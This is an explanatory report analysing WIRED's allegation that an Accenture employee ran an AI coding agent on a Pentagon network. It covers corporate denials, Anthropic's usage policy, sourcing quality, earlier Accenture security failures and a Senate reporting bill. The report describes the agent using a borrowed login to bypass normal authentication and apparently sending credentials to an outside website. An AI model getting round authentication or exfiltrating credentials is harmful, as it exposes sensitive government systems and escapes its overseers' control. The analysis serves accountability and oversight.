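The Justice Department announced several such settlements in 2025. In March, MORSECORP, a defense company in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 under SP 800-171, close to the maximum. An outside consultant later calculated a score of −142, and the department said the company waited almost a year before correcting the score it had reported.

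Raytheon, its parent company RTX and the cybersecurity firm Nightwing agreed in May to pay $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had not put the required controls on an internal development system that it used for unclassified work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. A former Raytheon engineering director had brought the case. In September the Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled for $875,000 over allegations that a laboratory lacked antivirus software and that the institution had submitted a misleading score. No court ruled on whether the allegations in either case were true.

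In advice for the heads of companies facing CMMC, Ancitus counts more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity cases in the 2025 fiscal year, an average of almost $6 million. Ancitus has an interest in making the risk look serious, but even these amounts are small compared with Accenture's reported $605 million in defense contracts. The $8.4 million settlement equals about 1.4% of that total. The threat of losing those contracts or being banned from bidding for new ones is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

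The cases also differ from the reported events because all three concerned false statements or missing controls, and none was based on a failure to report an incident. A contractor's silence about the agent would not automatically be a false claim. The risk grows if the contractor later makes a statement it knows to be untrue, such as an annual affirmation that it still meets SP 800-171. In 2026 the Pentagon also demanded that contractors certify they had removed Anthropic's products, which could create the same risk if the signer knew that an employee's agent was still running.

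Whether a company saves money by staying silent depends largely on the chance that someone else will reveal the incident. Suppose that reporting it carries a 5% risk of losing a contract worth $40 million in profit, an expected cost of $2 million. If the company stays silent and is exposed, it pays $10 million to settle and has a 50% chance of losing the contract, an expected cost of $30 million. With these invented figures, silence is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below about 7%. A manager may well believe the chance is that low, especially when only a few colleagues know. In the Accenture case, more than one person was willing to talk to a reporter.

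## The October 2026 report and the responses to it

WIRED asked Accenture, the Defense Department and Anthropic about the allegations for its article of 29 October 2026. Accenture denied them, the department declined to comment, and Anthropic pointed to its usage policy. Later news coverage, up to early December, repeats WIRED's article. It adds no new sources or corrections and mentions no official inquiry or letter from Congress about the case.

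### Accenture's denial

Bot Mutiny reproduces the three-sentence statement that an Accenture spokesperson gave WIRED. The spokesperson said "We take all concerns seriously", that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that the company had "fully complied with our legal and contractual obligations". When WIRED pressed for more, Accenture did not name the investigator or dispute that something one could call an incident had taken place.

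The word "independently" could mean several things. Accenture may have hired a law firm or a security company, which would have relied largely on records and witnesses that Accenture provided. Accenture's own compliance staff could also call themselves independent of the project's managers. A government investigator's finding would be much stronger evidence, but this is the least likely reading because Accenture would have had good reason to mention a government investigation.

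"Without merit" is a lawyer's phrase for a claim that fails, either because the events never happened or because they happened but broke no rule. Accenture did not dispute that there was an incident, which fits the second meaning better, but this is weak evidence because spokespeople often refuse to go beyond a prepared text.

It is also unclear which allegations the investigator examined. The investigation ended before Accenture answered WIRED, so somebody must have raised the matter earlier, perhaps an employee or WIRED itself in its first questions. If the complaint was that managers had failed to tell the government, the investigator may have looked mainly at the reporting rules and never read the agent's transcripts. Accenture's published statement includes no denial that an employee had connected Claude Code to a Pentagon system.

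### The Pentagon's refusal to comment

Bot Mutiny quotes a Defense Department spokesperson as telling WIRED that the department "does not comment on the status of its networks or systems". This is no evidence either way, since the department would presumably give the same answer if nothing had happened. One reason for such a policy is that confirming the leak of a login would tell anyone who had it that it was real. Another is that if the department denied every false report, people would take its silence about the others as confirmation.

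The department could probably answer some questions, such as when it first heard of the agent and whether the employee still works on its systems, without describing its networks. The more detailed retellings also contain no statement from the intelligence agencies that reportedly use the system.

### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic directed WIRED to its usage policy, which its users agree to follow. Bot Mutiny quotes two of the policy's terms. Users may not use Anthropic's products to "interfere with the operation of military bases and related infrastructure", and they may not "bypass security controls such as authentication systems, end point protection, or monitoring tools" without authorisation. 凤凰网 relays only the term about security controls.

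The term about military bases fits the reported events poorly because it appears to be aimed at sabotage, and by all accounts the employee wanted to get a programming job done.

The term about security controls fits much better, because one of WIRED's sources said the borrowed login let the agent bypass the normal login process. Whether the employee broke this term depends on its condition about authorisation. The employee presumably had permission to use the system, but not necessarily to give an outside program access to it. Anthropic is not reported to have accused the employee of breaking either term, or to have said whether it had identified the account.

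Even a clear breach would have left Anthropic with limited means of enforcement on a personal account:

| Measure | Could Anthropic take it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train Claude to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Writing code and starting a server are ordinary requests |
| Check sessions automatically for breaches | Yes | The check can't establish whether the Pentagon had approved the work |
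| Refuse connections from known military addresses | Yes, in principle | A laptop on a home connection has a different address |
| Close the account | Yes, once it knew of a breach | The user could open another or switch to a competitor's agent |
| Cancel the employee's Pentagon login | No | Only the system's owners can do this |
| Delete what the agent sent to the third-party website | No | Anthropic doesn't control that site |

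A prompt rarely shows who has authorised the work, because a developer with permission to use an agent on a government system could type the same request as one without it.

The policy is also an agreement between Anthropic and the user, so Accenture and the Pentagon were not parties to it for a personal account. Anthropic in effect placed the responsibility on the user by pointing to the policy. That is reasonable for a company whose customer may have misused its product, but it doesn't explain what Anthropic did when it learned of the allegations. None of the coverage mentions whether it closed the account, preserved the sessions or contacted the Pentagon.

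Anthropic and Accenture were also business partners. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Accenture announced a partnership in March around Cyber.AI, a security product that runs on Claude. Accenture had already installed it across its own systems, covering 1,600 applications and more than 500,000 APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate. Security scans that once took three to five days reportedly took less than an hour.

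The partnership gave each company a commercial reason not to blame the other in public, though there is no sign that it influenced their answers. It also means Accenture had approved Claude for some of its own work only weeks after the Pentagon began removing it. An employee who was used to Claude in another part of the business could have underestimated how different the rules were on a Pentagon system, but nobody has reported that this happened.

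### How good the sourcing is

WIRED appears to have reported the story carefully. The reporter, Vittoria Elliott, hedged the claim that the agent had sent out credentials, asked all three organisations for comment and withheld the website's name. WIRED must have known which website it was, because it connected the site with a NIST warning. That detail probably came from someone who had seen a record of the agent's work or heard about it from an investigator.

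It is less clear how close the sources were to the events. Bot Mutiny describes the person behind the starkest quotations as "a source aware of the incident" who was not authorised to speak to the press. The source could work for Accenture, the Pentagon or another contractor on the project, and may have learned of the agent from colleagues. People who talk without permission risk their jobs, so the source is less likely to have invented the story outright, but may still have held a grudge or honestly misunderstood what happened.

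The fuller retellings also don't mention any document supporting the sources, such as a log, an e-mail or an incident report. A dated log entry could settle more than another anonymous interview, because an expert could check it against what the system's owners know.

The number of articles about the case does not help establish what happened. InternetUA's *Claude з правами адміна* (2026), a Ukrainian version, credits the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which in turn credits WIRED. Several details differ from WIRED's account. InternetUA presents the transfer to the website as a fact, without WIRED's "appears", and calls the map detailed. It also reports that Accenture carried out the independent investigation itself, although Accenture had not told WIRED who did. Someone who read only this version would think the evidence was stronger, and the investigation less independent, than WIRED's account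 supports.

凤凰网's long Chinese retelling was more careful. It kept the hedge about the transfer, described the danger to the classified networks as a risk experts had raised, and noted that the sources and Accenture disagree.

But even an accurate retelling doesn't make the original more reliable. Suppose, using an invented number, that an article like WIRED's has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong. If thirty outlets repeat it, the chance is still 20%, because every retelling is wrong whenever the original is. If a second reporter had instead found different sources, also with a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, the chance that both reports were wrong would be only 4%, as long as their errors were unrelated.

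No second account had appeared by early December, but that is only weak evidence against WIRED's. Just over five weeks had passed, few reporters have sources on a system shared by intelligence agencies, and people who know about it may lose their clearances if they talk. Investigators also seldom announce what they are working on. In another case involving Accenture, prosecutors brought charges four years after the alleged conduct ended.

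### The FBI breach

WIRED's article also mentioned a recent failure by an Accenture contractor at the FBI. The FBI had confirmed much of that case, which probably made the new allegations easier to believe.

In *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*, Winter and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that the FBI removed the contractor on 5 October, 24 days before WIRED's article. Brett Leatherman, the FBI's cyber chief, blamed the contractor for missing a security patch but did not name the platform or the company that managed it. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the platform was PeopleSoft, Oracle's personnel management software, and that Accenture managed it.

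The hacking group ShinyHunters said it had used PeopleSoft to break into the FBI's job site in September. In June, Oracle had published a warning and fixes for a weakness in the software. If the hackers used that weakness, they did so about three months after a fix became available. The breach exposed personal details of thousands of FBI employees, including medical and psychiatric records and the street addresses of people who work with human sources of intelligence.

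Winter and Satter also quote Accenture as saying it was "proud to support the mission of the FBI" and would continue to do so, but it did not answer their questions about the patch. Its response to WIRED three weeks later was much firmer. The difference is slight evidence in Accenture's favour, because a company that knows an allegation is true has a reason to avoid a flat denial that could embarrass it later. But Accenture could hardly have denied that somebody had missed the patch when the FBI had just confirmed it.

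The FBI case also differs because outsiders reportedly broke in after someone missed a routine repair, whereas on NIPRNet an employee reportedly added a tool that nobody is known to have approved.

### The cloud-security prosecution

In December 2025, a federal grand jury in Washington indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) lists two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. Wire fraud, the most serious charge, carries up to 20 years in prison.

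Prosecutors allege that from about March 2020 to November 2021 Hillmer misled the government about the security of a cloud platform that the Army and other agencies used. She allegedly claimed that the platform met FedRAMP's "High" level and the Pentagon's impact levels 4 and 5, the levels for CUI, while knowing that it lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. She also allegedly told others to hide its true condition from outside assessors during tests.

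The indictment doesn't name the employer. FedScoop's *DOJ says government contractor misled agencies about platform’s FedRAMP compliance* linked it to Accenture through a deleted LinkedIn page whose dates matched those in the indictment. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) names the company's government arm, Accenture Federal Services. Accenture effectively confirmed the connection by telling FedScoop that it had reported the matter to the government after an internal review, had disclosed it in public filings and was cooperating with the investigation.

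Hillmer had not gone to trial by spring 2026. Her lawyers had asked for a bill of particulars (a more detailed account of the charges), and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard argument on the request on 29 April. She is presumed innocent unless a jury convicts her.

This case can support either view of Accenture's denial. The alleged deception lasted at least a year and a half, and FedScoop reports that employees and consultants had repeatedly warned that the platform lacked required controls. Prosecutors quote a private chat from July 2021 in which an employee wrote that "we've dodged" having to add multi-factor authentication for now. But Accenture says it investigated the matter and reported it without waiting for the government to find out. If so, the company has reported a serious problem at least once when staying silent might have been easier.

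Accenture's public filings are another possible source of information about the NIPRNet allegations, since the company disclosed the cloud matter there. None of the coverage cites a filing that mentions the allegations. A listed company generally has to disclose only what would matter to its investors, and one employee's agent might not matter to them.

### Accenture's own breach in July

In 2026 Accenture confirmed a breach of its own, according to eSecurity Planet's *Accenture Confirms Breach After Hacker Claims 35GB Data Theft*. A hacker using the name "888" claimed to have taken just over 35 gigabytes of source code in July and offered it for sale. The hacker said the files included access keys and tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

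Nobody has shown a link between this and the NIPRNet case, although both involve code and credentials and WIRED dates its events to the same year. Nor has anyone linked the NIPRNet case to the FBI breach or Hillmer's prosecution. A company with billions of dollars in government contracts runs many systems, and some will fail every year. Three unrelated failures might make a fourth less surprising, but they don't show whether this employee connected this agent.

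### Congress and official measures

None of the coverage connects the case with any official measure taken since WIRED's article. The rules most relevant to AI agents in Pentagon systems, including the software instruction of 8 September, predate the article, as does a GAO audit of 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the auditors found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. Only three of the ten authorised Responsible AI positions were filled in February 2026. More staff there might have produced clearer policy on agents, but each system's authorizing official makes the decisions about access to it.

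Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, sent a letter about President Trump's use of chatbots on the day WIRED's article appeared. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they asked the White House for a closed briefing by 11 November on matters such as record-keeping, security safeguards and past incidents with chatbots. Wilkinson's account of the letter doesn't mention Accenture or NIPRNet.

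The closest proposal in Congress also preceded the article. On 8 October, Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described an 18-page bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some further conditions. These companies would have to:

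- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery
- report serious weaknesses in a model, or worrying behaviour by it, within seven days of discovering that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete

Despite its title, the bill would probably not have covered the reported events. It targets companies that supply advanced AI models. Accenture has far more than $100 million in Pentagon contracts, but the threshold applies to deals for AI, and it is unclear from the coverage how much of Accenture's work would count.

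Anthropic is the more natural target, since it once had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It is uncertain whether that agreement would still count after the department cut ties with the company. Even if it did, Anthropic could report the agent's behaviour only after learning of it, and the seven days would begin only when it discovered that the problem was material. It might never notice an employee's private account.

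The bill would also have to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it would lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
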